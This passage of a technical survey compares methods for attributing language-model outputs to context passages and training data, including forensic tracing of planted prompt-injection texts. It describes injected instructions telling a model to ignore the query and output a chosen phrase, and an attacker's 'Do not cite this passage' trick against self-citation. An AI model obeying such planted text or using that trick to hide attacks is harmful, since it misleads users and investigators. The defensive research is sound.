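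$$a_i=\frac{1}{2^{n-1}}\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

Every subset of passages counts equally here, whereas the Shapley value gives equal weight to every order in which the passages can be added. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared the two weightings on prompts, weighting subsets equally identified more influential passages, especially with few calls to the model.

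### An example with three passages

Suppose a prompt contains passages A, B and C, where C is irrelevant, and the probability of the response is always either 0 or 1. A and B may each state the answer, so that either is enough, or the response may require both. Wang and colleagues give an example of the second case, in which A is "Alice is taller than Bob", B is "Bob is taller than Charlie", and the response is that Alice is taller than Charlie.

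| Method | Scores of A, B, C if A or B is enough | Scores of A, B, C if the model needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Single-text contribution | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Shapley values | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Linear fit over all subsets | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |

LOO fails in the first case because removing either passage leaves the answer unchanged. Single-text contribution fails in the second because neither passage alone produces the answer. With Shapley values, A gets the credit when it comes before B in the first case and after B in the second. Each happens in half of all orders.

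The linear fit can be checked by hand by averaging the change in probability when A is added to each of the four subsets without it: the empty set, {B}, {C} and {B, C}. In the first case, adding A raises the probability from 0 to 1 for the two subsets without B and changes nothing for the other two, so the average is 0.5. In the second case, adding A changes only the two subsets with B, and the average is again 0.5. The fitted line is off by 0.25 for all eight probabilities in both cases, but it still gives A and B higher scores than C. ContextCite's numbers would differ because it works in log-odds and samples the subsets.

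Shapley values and the linear fit give different scores when the context has more copies. If any one of five passages is enough, each has a Shapley value of 0.2 but a weight of only 1/16 in the linear fit. A random subset has a 1 in 32 chance of leaving out all five. With 32 subsets, there is more than a one-in-three chance that every subset contains at least one copy, which leaves no effect for the fit to detect. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suspect that their linear model fails when many sources repeat the same information. LIME can do even worse if it gives much more weight to subsets close to the full prompt, because its scores then approach those of LOO.

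### Why the best method can change with the model

Whether one passage is enough to produce an answer depends on the model as well as the text. Suppose a prompt contains two instructions to give the same wrong answer. One model gives that answer if either instruction is present. Another, trained to resist such attacks, gives it only if both are present. Single-text contribution identifies both instructions on the first model and neither on the second, while LOO does the reverse. The ranking of the two methods therefore flips between the models.

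Knowledge from training can have a similar effect. Suppose the question is which country a woman was born in. Passage A says that she was born in Lyon, and passage B says that Lyon is in France. If a model learned in training where Lyon is, it needs only A, so LOO and single-text contribution both give the correct scores, 1 for A and 0 for B. If a model needs both passages, LOO gives each a score of 1, while single-text contribution gives each a score of 0.

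Security researchers usually run attribution only on attacks that succeeded. A model that cannot combine passages never works out an answer that depends on two of them, so a weaker model's successful attacks will be mostly cases where one passage was enough. Such cases favour single-text contribution. Comparing a weaker model with a stronger one on the same benchmark may therefore involve different kinds of cases for each model.

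Wang and colleagues tested planted texts that work only together. One text gave Bob's favourite phrase as "No idea", and the other told the model to ignore the query and output Bob's favourite phrase. For this test, they replaced their usual model, Llama-3.1-8B, with GPT-4o-mini because it was better at reasoning across several texts. Single-text contribution found 14% of the planted texts, while their own method, TracLLM, found 95%.

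### TracLLM's search

TracLLM reduces the number of calls by scoring groups of passages. It splits the context in half repeatedly until there are more than K groups, where K is the number of passages it should return. It then scores each group with an existing method, keeps the K highest-scoring groups, splits each of those in half and scores again. The search stops when every remaining group is a single passage.

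With 200 passages and K = 5, the search starts with eight groups of 25. It keeps five, splits them into ten, and repeats, scoring at most 58 groups over six rounds. Shapley values with 20 shuffles then take about 1,160 calls, compared with 4,000 for scoring each passage separately. The prompts also get shorter each round because the search drops the text of discarded groups.

Wang and colleagues also average only the largest fifth of the rises that a group produces across shuffles. In the three-passage example, A and B then score about 1 in both cases, because the shuffles that show no effect drop out. Averaging this way may also overrate passages with erratic effects. They also run the search with single-text contribution, LOO and Shapley values, double the LOO scores, and give each passage the highest of its three scores. Because a passage needs to score well on only one of the three, TracLLM's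 rank should depend less than LOO's on whether a particular model needs one passage or several.

### When the search is certain to succeed

Wang and colleagues prove that TracLLM returns every responsible passage under three assumptions:

- **The output is all-or-nothing.** The model gives exactly the original output either whenever the prompt contains at least one responsible passage (an *existence game*), or only when it contains all of them (a *unanimity game*).
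- K is at least the number of responsible passages.
- The search uses exact Shapley values, with v(S) equal to 1 if the output matches and 0 if it doesn't.

The proof shows that each round keeps every group containing a responsible passage. A group with no responsible passage never changes the output, so its Shapley value is 0. A group with at least one has a positive value, because adding it to an empty context produces the output in an existence game, and adding it last produces the output in a unanimity game. There are at most K responsible passages, so at most K groups have positive values, and the method keeps them all.

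Real models break the first assumption most often. Their probabilities are graded, and irrelevant passages shift them slightly. *AttnTrace* notes that even a change in the context's length can shift them. Irrelevant groups then have small positive or negative scores, and one can outrank a group whose responsible passage has only a weak effect. How often this happens depends on how sharply the model's probabilities respond to the responsible passages. The proof also uses an exact match, while the experiments use the probability of the response, so the proof does not strictly cover them.

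The proof also does not cover some all-or-nothing outputs. Suppose the model gives the output if its context contains passage D, or both A and B. If B and D land in the same group, that group is enough to produce the output, and adding A's group changes nothing. A scores 0 and the search may discard it, although its exact Shapley value among single passages is 1/6. Passages that argue against the output cause a related problem, because a group that contains both a planted falsehood and its correction may score close to zero.

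The other two assumptions, that the attacker plants at most K passages and that the Shapley values are exact, are easier to check. An attacker can plant more than K passages, in which case Wang and colleagues remove the top K and repeat the search until the output changes. This took 2.11 runs on average with ten planted instructions. The Shapley values are not exact when the search samples shuffles. With 20 shuffles and five interchangeable instructions in separate groups, each group has about a 1% chance per round of scoring zero by chance, though single-text contribution would normally keep it in the search.

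The proof therefore doesn't guarantee that TracLLM works on every model. Wang and colleagues infer from it that an attacker will struggle to plant text that is both effective and hard to trace. This inference is plausible for direct instructions that a model either follows or ignores, but less clearly so for text that only shifts the answer slightly.

### Gradients

The gradient method asks how much the response's probability would change if the numbers that represent each token (its *embedding*) changed slightly. It adds up the absolute values of these sensitivities over the tokens of a passage:

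$$a_i=\sum_{t\in i}\Big\lVert\frac{\partial\log p(R\mid N,Q)}{\partial e_t}\Big\rVert_1$$

Here e_t is the embedding of token t. The method takes one forward and one backward pass through the model. Wang and colleagues use the gradient of the probability, while Cohen-Wang and colleagues use the gradient of its logarithm. For a given output, the two gradients differ only by a constant factor, so they rank passages identically.

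Gradients measure the effect of tiny changes to an embedding, which are very different from deleting a passage. If either of two passages is enough to support the answer, a small change to one may leave the answer's probability unchanged, so the gradient can miss both, as LOO does. Wang and colleagues suspect that gradients also become noisy in long contexts.

### Attention

A transformer has many attention *heads* in each layer. For every token it processes, a head divides a total weight of 1 among that token and the ones before it, and takes more information from tokens with more weight. The simplest attention method averages these weights over all heads and all tokens of the response:

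$$a_i=\frac{1}{LH|R|}\sum_{t\in i}\sum_{r\in R}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\text{Attn}_{lh}(r,t)$$

L is the number of layers, H is the number of heads per layer, and Attn_lh(r, t) is the weight that head h of layer l gives to prompt token t when processing response token r. The method takes one call to the model. Cohen-Wang and colleagues sum over the tokens of a passage, as here, while *AttnTrace* averages over them, so the two versions can rank passages of unequal length differently.

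A high weight means that a head read a token, which may or may not have affected the response. In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' tests, this average came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. One possible reason is that it treats all heads alike. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, show three heads of Phi-3.5-mini at work on a question about field goals. One attended to the distances that appear in the answer, and the other two attended to seemingly unrelated text. Their method, AT2, gives each head its own coefficient:

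$$a_i=\sum_{l,h}\theta_{lh}\,\text{Attn}_{lh}(R,i)$$

where Attn_lh(R, i) is the head's weight on passage i, averaged over the response. To learn the coefficients θ, AT2 removes random sets of passages from a collection of training prompts and looks for the θ whose scores best predict the effects. This happens once per model, after which each new output takes one call.

The coefficients AT2 learns for attention heads apply to only one model. Llama-3-8B has 1,024 heads and Llama-3-70B has 5,120, with no known correspondence between them. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) looked for heads whose attention clearly picks out the answer in the prompt. It found one in layer 18 of Vicuna, an older chat model, and others in layers 17 and 27 of Llama-3-8B. AT2 has to be retrained for each new model, so its quality there also depends on the training prompts. *AttnTrace*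 argues that the useful heads may change with the task as well.

*AttnTrace* keeps all heads and changes how it averages over tokens and passages. Attention tends to pile up on a few tokens, such as full stops, so the method averages only the five tokens with the highest weights in each passage. It also handles repeated instructions. Because the weights of a head add up to 1, passages with the same message have to share them. If m tokens look identical to a head, none of them can receive more than 1/m. *AttnTrace* therefore draws B = 30 random subsets, each with 40% of the passages, so that fewer copies compete at once:

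$$a_i=\frac1B\sum_{b:\,i\in S_b}e(S_b,i)$$

where e(S_b, i) is the five-token average for passage i within subset S_b. The sum is divided by 30 however many subsets contain the passage. On average 12 do, but the number varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 2.7. Two passages that attract equal attention can therefore easily end up with scores 20% apart. More subsets would shrink this error.

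Attention methods avoid the failures in the three-passage example. If the model needs both A and B and a subset contains only A, the response becomes improbable. The researcher still supplies the response text, so attention heads can still attend to A. However, attention may not match influence, and how well it matches can differ between models.

### Asking a model to cite its sources

*Self-citation* numbers the passages, shows a model the query and the answer, and asks it to list the K passages that mattered most, in order. It takes one call, in which the model must generate a reply.

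The result is the model's judgment about the answer and isn't based on a measurement. A model that follows instructions poorly may also cite poorly, so the method should rank higher with more capable models. Wang and colleagues also tried GPT-4o as the citing model for answers written by Llama-3.1-8B, but GPT-4o can only judge which passages look responsible for those answers. An attacker can also interfere with the citations. When Wang and colleagues appended "Do not cite this passage" to the planted texts, GPT-4o's precision on one dataset fell from 0.88 to 0.50.

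### When the response contains its own evidence

Researchers often attribute one sentence of a response while keeping the earlier sentences fixed. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe how this can hide a source. In their example, the response is "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", and the birth year comes from the prompt. Removing the passage with the birth year barely affects the second sentence, because the year is still in the first. Methods that measure the effect of removing passages then find no source for the man's age.

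This matters more for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. If the reasoning repeats every relevant fact from the prompt and a researcher holds it fixed, removing passages from the prompt changes little, and all scores fall towards zero. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* treats tracing the answer back to sentences of the reasoning as a separate task, *thought attribution*. Researchers who compare a model that reasons first with one that answers directly therefore have to specify which text stays fixed, or they will mistake a difference in set-up for a difference between models.

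### What each method needs from the model

| Method | Calls per output | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | n + 1, long | Probability of a given response |
| Single-text contribution | n, short | Probability of a given response |
| Shapley values | About n per shuffle | Probability of a given response |
| LIME, ContextCite | One per random subset, often 32 to 500 | Probability of a given response |
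| TracLLM | About 1,300 for 200 passages and K = 5 | Probability of a given response |
| Gradient | One, plus a backward pass | Gradients |
| Plain attention | One | Attention weights |
| AT2 | One, after training | Attention weights, plus probabilities for training |
| *AttnTrace* | 30, each with 40% of the passages | Attention weights |
| Self-citation | One, with a written reply | Text only |

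Of these methods, only self-citation runs unchanged on a closed model that returns nothing but text. Some services also return the probabilities of the tokens the model generates, but these are not enough for the removal methods, which need the probability of a *fixed* response under a changed prompt.

Wang and colleagues work around this by having the model answer again from the reduced context. They replace v(S) with the BLEU score, which measures how many word sequences the new answer shares with the original. BLEU is coarser than a probability. If the model always picks the most probable token, and a token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.60, the model still picks it and the BLEU score doesn't change. BLEU also gives a lower score to an answer that expresses the same meaning in different words. When a study uses probabilities for open models and BLEU for closed ones, any difference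 between the two groups' results may come from the measure.

Gradients and attention weights have no such substitute, so researchers need a proxy model. *AttnTrace* traces an output of GPT-5 by feeding the prompt and response to Llama-3.1-8B and reading Llama's attention weights.

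## Benchmarks that run the same training-data methods on several models

Much of the evidence on whether training-data methods rank in the same order across language models comes from DATE-LM, which Jiao and colleagues published in the benchmarks track of NeurIPS 2025. It has three tasks. In *training data selection*, each method picks examples to train a model on and is judged by how well that model does on later tests. In *toxicity filtering*, each method looks for a few unsafe examples among thousands of harmless ones. In *factual attribution*, each method looks for the corrupted examples that caused a model to learn a false fact.

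Toxicity filtering and factual attribution both use Pythia-1B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.1-8B. Pythia-1B and Llama-3.2-1B are about equal in size but come from different makers, EleutherAI and Meta. The two Llama models differ in size, but they also belong to different releases, and Jiao and colleagues fine-tuned them differently. To save memory, they used one example per training step on the 8B model and four on the 1B models, so the 8B model took four times as many steps over the same five passes through the data.

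### Selecting training data

Each part of the selection task uses only one model, so it provides little evidence about whether results hold across models. The pre-training part does compare the same model at two points in its training. Jiao and colleagues trained a Pythia-1B from scratch on web text and saved it after 10,000 and 30,000 steps. They then trained each saved copy for another 200 steps on the texts a method had selected and averaged its scores on seven tests.

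| Method | After 10,000 steps | After 30,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| MATES | 47.76 | 50.13 |
| Gradient cosine | 47.56 | 50.26 |
| Representation similarity | 47.54 | 50.23 |
| BM25 | 47.49 | 50.26 |
| Random selection | 46.73 | 49.83 |

MATES trains a small model to predict how much each text would help. It fell from first of the four methods to last, but the gaps are tiny. Repeating a run with another seed changed the average by up to 0.1 points. DATE-LM's *Data Attribution Methods Leaderboards* also list slightly different scores for MATES at 10,000 steps. Those scores average 47.51 on the same seven tests, which would put MATES third, so its first place may be due to chance in a single run.

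For fine-tuning, Jiao and colleagues used only Llama-3.1-8B and tested general knowledge, mathematics and reasoning. Neither gradient cosine nor LESS beat the average of three random selections on any test. When a method does no better than random selection on one model, its rank there is a poor predictor of its rank on another.

### Finding unsafe examples

For toxicity filtering, Jiao and colleagues hid 66 to 97 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless chats and fine-tuned each model on the mixture. Every method then ranked the training examples by their influence on a separate set of 10 or 30 unsafe examples. They repeated the test with unsafe examples from ToxicChat, XSTest-response and JailbreakBench. A harder version adds 66 to 121 safe examples that look like the unsafe ones, such as a refusal to answer a harmful question.

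The measure is the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision over all levels of recall. It is 1 if all unsafe examples rank above the rest, and about 0.01 if the order is random. The table gives averages over the three datasets.

| Method | Pythia-1B, simple | Llama-3.2-1B, simple | Llama-3.1-8B, simple | Pythia-1B, harder | Llama-3.2-1B, harder | Llama-3.1-8B, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
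| Representation similarity | 0.672 | 0.759 | 0.989 | 0.498 | 0.597 | 0.585 |
| LESS | 0.704 | 0.695 | 0.627 | 0.515 | 0.481 | 0.372 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.584 | 0.686 | 0.567 | 0.466 | 0.510 | 0.442 |
| EK-FAC | 0.571 | 0.609 | not run | 0.313 | 0.334 | not run |
| DataInf | 0.563 | 0.552 | not run | 0.328 | 0.304 | not run |
| Gradient dot product | 0.522 | 0.550 | 0.371 | 0.326 | 0.302 | 0.234 |

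In the simple version, the six methods rank almost identically on the two 1B models. Only LESS and representation similarity swap places, so 14 of 15 pairs of methods keep the same order and Kendall's tau is 0.87. In the harder version, four pairs change order and tau drops to 0.47.

All four of those changes happen within two groups of methods. Representation similarity, LESS and gradient cosine, which compare directions, all beat EK-FAC, DataInf and the dot product on both models. LESS ranks first on Pythia but third on Llama-3.2-1B. Some of the changes may be noise, because the bottom three scores on Pythia in the harder version are within 0.015 of each other, and Jiao and colleagues give no error bars for this task.

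The ranking of methods was more consistent across models than their scores were. In the simple version, representation similarity scored 0.989 at finding the unsafe examples on the 8B model and 0.759 on Llama-3.2-1B. In the harder version, which added safe look-alikes, the larger model lost its advantage, scoring 0.585 to the smaller model's 0.597. This suggests that the 8B model's hidden states separate unsafe requests from ordinary chat but are much worse at separating a harmful answer from a refusal. WildGuard, a classifier trained to recognise unsafe text, fell only from 0.827 to 0.817, and no attribution method beat it in the harder version.

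The target texts in these experiments are answers from the datasets and are the same for all models. When Jiao and colleagues instead used Pythia's own unsafe answers as targets, gradient cosine's score on XSTest-response fell from 0.647 to 0.006, no better than a random order. The table therefore shows how well methods find training texts related to a fixed set of unsafe examples, not how well they would explain what each model actually wrote.

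### Averages that agree and datasets that don't

Four methods ran on all three models. Ranked by their averages, they come in the same order on both Llama models, in both versions of the task. The order differs between Pythia and Llama-3.2-1B, so the ranking seems to depend on model family but not on size.

The individual datasets do not support that conclusion. Calculated from the published scores for each dataset and version, tau averages 0.39 between the two 1B models and 0.17 between the two Llama models. On the simple version of JailbreakBench, for example, all three gradient methods score 1.000 on Llama-3.2-1B, and representation similarity comes last with 0.854. On the 8B model, representation similarity comes first with 0.980, and the dot product falls to 0.274.

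The averages agree partly because of ToxicChat. On that dataset, representation similarity scores 0.632 with Llama-3.2-1B, while the other three methods all score below 0.3. That result gives representation similarity the highest average, although it doesn't lead on either of the other datasets. A developer whose data resembles JailbreakBench would choose poorly by relying on the average.

Six comparisons of four methods are too few to establish that model size matters more than model family, but they do show that identical averages are weak evidence of a stable ranking of the methods.

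### Tracing false facts

For factual attribution, Jiao and colleagues chose 20 entities, such as Italy, and replaced each one with a wrong entity in half of its training examples. In one corrupted example, the cheese caciocavallo comes from Canada. A model trained on such examples may also answer that Pietro Ferrero, an Italian, died in Canada. The methods have to trace this false answer to the corrupted examples. The training set contains 5,473 examples, including 3,000 about other facts.

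The researchers measured recall at 50 and *mean reciprocal rank* (MRR). A question's reciprocal rank is 1 if the highest-ranked correct example is first, 1/2 if it is second, 1/3 if it is third, and so on. MRR is the average over all questions.

| Method | Recall, Pythia-1B | Recall, Llama-3.2-1B | Recall, Llama-3.1-8B | MRR, Pythia-1B | MRR, Llama-3.2-1B | MRR, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
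| Gradient cosine | 0.493 | 0.584 | 0.626 | 0.836 | 0.839 | 0.970 |
| LESS | 0.500 | 0.573 | 0.491 | 0.772 | 0.807 | 0.991 |
| Representation similarity | 0.376 | 0.552 | 0.625 | 0.790 | 0.758 | 0.965 |
| EK-FAC | 0.465 | 0.485 | not run | 0.766 | 0.881 | not run |
| DataInf | 0.472 | 0.475 | not run | 0.765 | 0.785 | not run |
| Gradient dot product | 0.466 | 0.465 | 0.226 | 0.768 | 0.786 | 0.303 |
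| BM25 | 0.305 | 0.236 | 0.313 | 0.771 | 0.683 | 0.826 |

Gradient cosine has the highest MRR on Pythia, EK-FAC on Llama-3.2-1B and LESS on the 8B model. When methods are ranked by MRR, only 11 of the 21 pairs keep their order between the two 1B models, which gives a tau of 0.05. Ranking by recall gives a tau of 0.43 for the same two models and the same attributions, so how stable the ranking looks depends heavily on the measure.

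Part of the instability is probably noise, because the test sets are small. Jiao and colleagues' training-set figures imply about 275 test questions, and they kept only those that a model answered with the planted false entity in all five runs. Pythia gave the planted answer to about 9% of the questions, Llama-3.2-1B to 14% and the 8B model to 44%. That leaves at most about 25 questions for Pythia, 37 for Llama-3.2-1B and 120 for the 8B model.

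With 25 questions, moving the top correct example from first to second place on one question lowers MRR by 0.02. Five of the seven methods on Pythia score between 0.765 and 0.772, so their order is not meaningful. EK-FAC's lead of 0.042 on Llama-3.2-1B equals about two such moves.

Each model also answered a different set of questions. BM25 doesn't use the model, so the questions must cause the variation in its MRR, which is 0.771, 0.683 and 0.826 on the three sets. That variation is larger than most of the gaps between methods. Recall also has a ceiling that depends on the entities in the questions, because each entity has about 60 corrupted examples on average and the list has only 50 places. Comparing methods within one column is fair, but a rise from one column to the next may come from the questions.

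The dot product's drop in recall on the 8B model is too large to dismiss in this way. Its recall falls from 0.465 on Llama-3.2-1B to 0.226, while BM25's rises. Gradient cosine reaches 0.626 with the same gradients, so the dot product's errors must come from the gradients' lengths.

### Checking the rankings by retraining

Jiao and colleagues also removed the ten highest-ranked examples per entity, retrained each model and measured the share of false answers that remained. A lower share means the method was better at finding examples that contributed to those answers.

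| Method | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient cosine | 0.127 | 0.102 | 0.010 |
| LESS | 0.124 | 0.148 | 0.230 |
| Representation similarity | 0.133 | 0.283 | 0.202 |
| EK-FAC | 0.155 | 0.148 | not run |
| DataInf | 0.155 | 0.194 | not run |
| Gradient dot product | 0.170 | 0.241 | 0.325 |
| BM25 | 0.179 | 0.222 | 0.273 |

The winner is more consistent in this table. Gradient cosine is best on both Llama models and only 0.003 behind LESS on Pythia. LESS had the highest MRR on the 8B model, but removing the examples it chose left 23% of the false answers, compared with 1% for gradient cosine. MRR depends only on the rank of the first correct example, so a method can score almost perfectly and still miss most of the others. Below first place, the order again varies between models. Representation similarity ranks third on Pythia, last on Llama-3.2-1B and second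 of five on the 8B model.

On an older test set, FTRACE, the order of BM25 and LESS is the same on all three models but reverses when the measure changes, so a stable ranking can still mislead. FTRACE uses true facts, and its supporting texts often share words with the questions. BM25 had the best recall on every model, with 0.780, 0.858 and 0.866, while no other method exceeded 0.450. But when Jiao and colleagues removed each method's top ten examples and retrained, the share of correct answers fell further with LESS than with BM25 on every model. On the 8B model, it fell to 0.293 with LESS and 0.393 with BM25.

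### Does cosine similarity always beat the dot product?

Jiao and colleagues conclude that methods based on cosine similarity consistently outperform those based on dot products. The cleanest test is between gradient cosine and the gradient dot product, because both use the same gradients. In toxicity filtering, the two can be compared 18 times, once for each combination of model, dataset and version. Cosine wins 15, ties one and loses two. Both losses are on ToxicChat with the 8B model, and the gap is large in the simple version (0.280 against 0.470). In factual attribution, cosine wins on all three models by recall, MRR and retraining.

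EK-FAC, a dot product with a correction for curvature, is a more serious exception. On Llama-3.2-1B, it beats every cosine method by MRR but trails them all by recall. It also beats gradient cosine in three of the four comparisons on ToxicChat. Cosine's advantage over the plain dot product therefore holds up well across these models, but its advantage over curvature-corrected methods is less reliable, and DATE-LM provides no evidence on the latter at 8B.

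The comparison also mixes two choices that a researcher can make separately, whether to correct for curvature and whether to divide by length. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) introduces TrackStar, a method that does both. It adjusts each gradient by the optimiser's running measures and by a curvature estimate, then takes the cosine. The curvature estimate also reduces the weight of directions that all the test questions share, such as those that reflect the wording of the question template.

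Chang and colleagues tested these parts on an 8-billion-parameter model they had trained themselves. Each version of the method searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences for text supporting each of 5,415 facts. Besides MRR, they measured a *tail-patch score*, which is how much the probability of the correct answer rose when they trained the finished model for one more step on a retrieved text.

| Method | MRR | Tail-patch score |
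|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 0.064 | +0.35% |
| The same, divided by length | 0.266 | +0.65% |
| Divided by length, with standard curvature correction | 0.290 | +0.85% |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | +0.90% |
| BM25 | 0.592 | +0.41% |

Dividing by length accounts for most of the gain in MRR, and correcting for curvature adds to it. The two corrections that DATE-LM compares, cosine and EK-FAC, may therefore work better together.

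The plain dot product failed again when the researchers searched all 365 million texts in the model's training data. With an optimiser correction alone, its MRR was 0.003, and dividing by length as well raised that to 0.252. Without that division, the method often retrieved long, irrelevant texts with large gradients. The 8B models in the two studies had different makers and training data, so the dot product's weakness is unlikely to be specific to Llama.

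The number of candidates can change a result even on the same model. In Chang and colleagues' replication, TRAK had an MRR of 0.401 when it searched a few hundred candidates per fact and 0.001 when it searched all 19.6 million sentences. They trace the failure partly to TRAK applying its confidence factor once per text instead of once per token. DATE-LM's sets of 5,000 to 10,000 examples are much smaller than that full set, so its rankings may not hold for a search through real pre-training data.

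### What changes with size in TrackStar

Chang and colleagues trained models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on the same text in the same order. These models come much closer to differing only in size than the two Llama models do. But the study compared methods only on the largest model and tested only TrackStar across sizes, so it cannot show whether the ranking of methods depends on size.

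Chang and colleagues address a different question, which is whether the texts that influence a model also state the fact. TrackStar's MRR rose with model size and the amount of training, meaning its top-ranked texts more often supported the answer. Chang and colleagues infer that more capable models rely more on texts that state the facts. TrackStar may also be more accurate on larger models, which would raise its MRR if models rely on those texts.

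Even at 8 billion parameters, many of the texts that influenced the model's answer did not contain the fact. Some mentioned only one of the names involved, or made a common answer such as "English" more likely in general. One training step on a sentence that states the fact raised the probability of the answer by 0.52%, compared with 0.90% for texts that TrackStar selected.

The comparison between sizes also depends on how much TrackStar compresses each gradient, which it reduces to 65,536 numbers. Keeping more numbers had almost stopped improving the results for the two smaller models but was still improving them for the largest, the 8B model. The 8B model's scores are therefore probably too low, and the true increase with size may be steeper than measured.

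### Whether the task or the model moves the order more

DATE-LM's detection scores allow a rough comparison between changing the model and changing the dataset. For the four methods that ran on every model, tau averages 0.31 between two models on the same dataset and 0.24 between two datasets on the same model. Both values are low, and the difference is too small to say whether the model or the dataset matters more. Testing a method on the right model with the wrong kind of data may be as misleading as testing it on the wrong model with the right kind of data.

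A larger study, *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026), covers 12 methods, five tasks and seven models from three families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. It measures how much the methods agree with each other but doesn't test which are right. For each model and task, the researchers arranged the methods in a tree, with similarly scoring methods on neighbouring branches, and then correlated the trees.

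When similarity between methods was measured by the rank correlation of their scores, trees for different models on the same task had an average correlation of 0.87, and trees for different tasks on the same model averaged 0.75. So which methods resemble each other depends somewhat more on the task than on the model. This is useful for replacing a method with one that needs less compute, because two methods that agree on one model will probably agree on the next. But the trees only show which methods give similar scores, so the best method on one model could be the worst on another even if the tree stayed the same.

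Schoenegger and Roth found almost no rank correlation between DataInf's approximation and the plain gradient methods, which casts doubt on the expectation that DataInf ranks examples much like the dot product. In DATE-LM, the average detection scores of DataInf and the dot product on Llama-3.2-1B differ by only 0.002. Two methods can be equally accurate and still rank examples differently, so similar benchmark scores do not make them interchangeable.

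*Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior* (2026) compares BM25 with K-FAC, the predecessor of EK-FAC, on six models from five families. Influence rankings predicted BM25's top texts better than BM25 predicted the most influential ones. Gemma3-1B differed slightly, as the two predictions became equally good in the middle of the ranking. The relation between methods was again fairly stable across models, but the study doesn't establish which method would be best on each model.

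### Other evidence from 2025 and 2026

The choice of layers may explain some differences between model sizes. *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* (2026) reports that the influence signal peaks sharply in the output layer and that the peak grows with model size. A study that takes gradients from the same few layers of every model could therefore capture more of the signal at one size than at another. Researchers disagree on which layers to use. *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (2025), which tested models of several types and sizes, contradicts earlier advice to prefer the first layers.

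In July 2026, the DATE-LM leaderboards listed no methods beyond those in the original paper, and had no results for EK-FAC or DataInf on the 8B model. Each leaderboard also ranked results from all models together. For factual attribution, gradient cosine on Llama-3.1-8B came first, ahead of methods tested on smaller models with different questions.

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used one method, EK-FAC, to find the fine-tuning examples that most affect whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions. They tested it on OLMo2-1B, OLMo2-7B, Qwen3.5-2B and Gemma3-4B. Deleting the examples EK-FAC found, or doubling their weight, had no reliable effect on any of the four models. Rewriting their answers changed the models' behaviour much more than rewriting the answers of random examples did. So EK-FAC found useful examples on all four models, but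 its scores did not predict what deleting them would do.

The effect of rewriting examples changed over the course of training, and the pattern differed between models. Rewriting the examples that EK-FAC scored as most helpful for declining often had a large early effect that later faded, while the effect of rewriting those it scored as most harmful could keep growing. On Gemma3-4B, however, rewriting the harmful examples did not produce the largest final change. Luo and colleagues suggest that differences in the models' pre-training data may explain this variation.

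## Retraining experiments: whether data influences small and large models alike

Without using an attribution method, researchers can test whether training data affects two models in the same way. They train both on one set of texts, repeat this with other sets, and check whether the sets that lower one model's loss also lower the other's. If data affects a small proxy model and a large model differently, even perfect attribution scores for the proxy would be wrong for the large model.

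### Ten training sets

Khaddaj and colleagues ran this experiment on language models with 40 million to 760 million parameters, all of one GPT-2-style design. They used the smaller models to predict the behaviour of the largest, the *reference model*.

They used ten training sets. Six were samples of existing collections, including Wikipedia, books, research papers and Markdown files. The other four came from algorithms that choose web text to improve results on particular tests. One of these four contained the texts that an algorithm rated most harmful to those results. The experiment went as follows:

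1. Train a small model and a reference model on each of the ten sets.
2. Measure the average loss of every model on a test set.
3. Correlate the ten losses of the small models with the ten losses of the reference models.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for six test sets.

Two of the test sets, C4 and the Pile, are general text. SQuAD and TriviaQA contain factual questions. In LAMBADA, the model has to predict the last word of a passage, and in HellaSwag it has to choose the right ending to a short description.

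Models with 57 million parameters took 175 times less compute to train than the reference model, and their losses generally tracked its losses closely. With 40-million-parameter models, which took 370 times less compute, the correlation stayed high on four test sets but was weaker on SQuAD and TriviaQA. The paper is not fully consistent about these sizes: according to its appendix, the small model in the main comparison had 82 million parameters and took 85 times less compute, and a 37-million-parameter model was only slightly weaker on SQuAD. It is therefore uncertain how small a model can be and still be useful.

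A high correlation is also easier to reach when the training sets are as different as novels and Markdown files. Suppose nine of the ten sets are equally good, so that their losses differ only by noise, and the tenth is worse on both models by six times the size of that noise. The correlation is then about 0.78, even though the small model's losses give no information about how to order the other nine. A high correlation across ten very different sets therefore doesn't show that a small model can help a developer choose between two similar sets of web text.

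### Why a model that only guesses can still predict

On HellaSwag and on COPA, a test of everyday cause and effect, some small models did no better than random guessing. Their losses still correlated highly with those of the reference model, which did much better than chance.

A small model's loss can predict a change in a large model's accuracy even when the small model's own accuracy does not, because loss can change while the chosen answer stays the same. Suppose a small model gives a wrong ending a probability of 0.30. It gives the right ending a probability of 0.10 after training on set A and 0.15 after training on set B. It chooses the wrong ending both times, so its accuracy is the same, but its loss on the right ending is 2.30 with set A and 1.90 with set B. If set B also helps the large model, the right ending may become more likely than the wrong one there, and the large model would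 then choose correctly.

Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, found the same pattern in a larger experiment. They used small models to predict which training sets would give a 1-billion-parameter model the highest accuracy. On two programming tests, the small models' accuracy was almost useless as a predictor, but the probability they gave to correct answers correctly predicted the better of two training sets about 80% of the time. On two mathematics tests, neither measure predicted the large model's accuracy. As the small model approached the size of the large one, the advantage of probabilities disappeared and accuracy usually became the better predictor.

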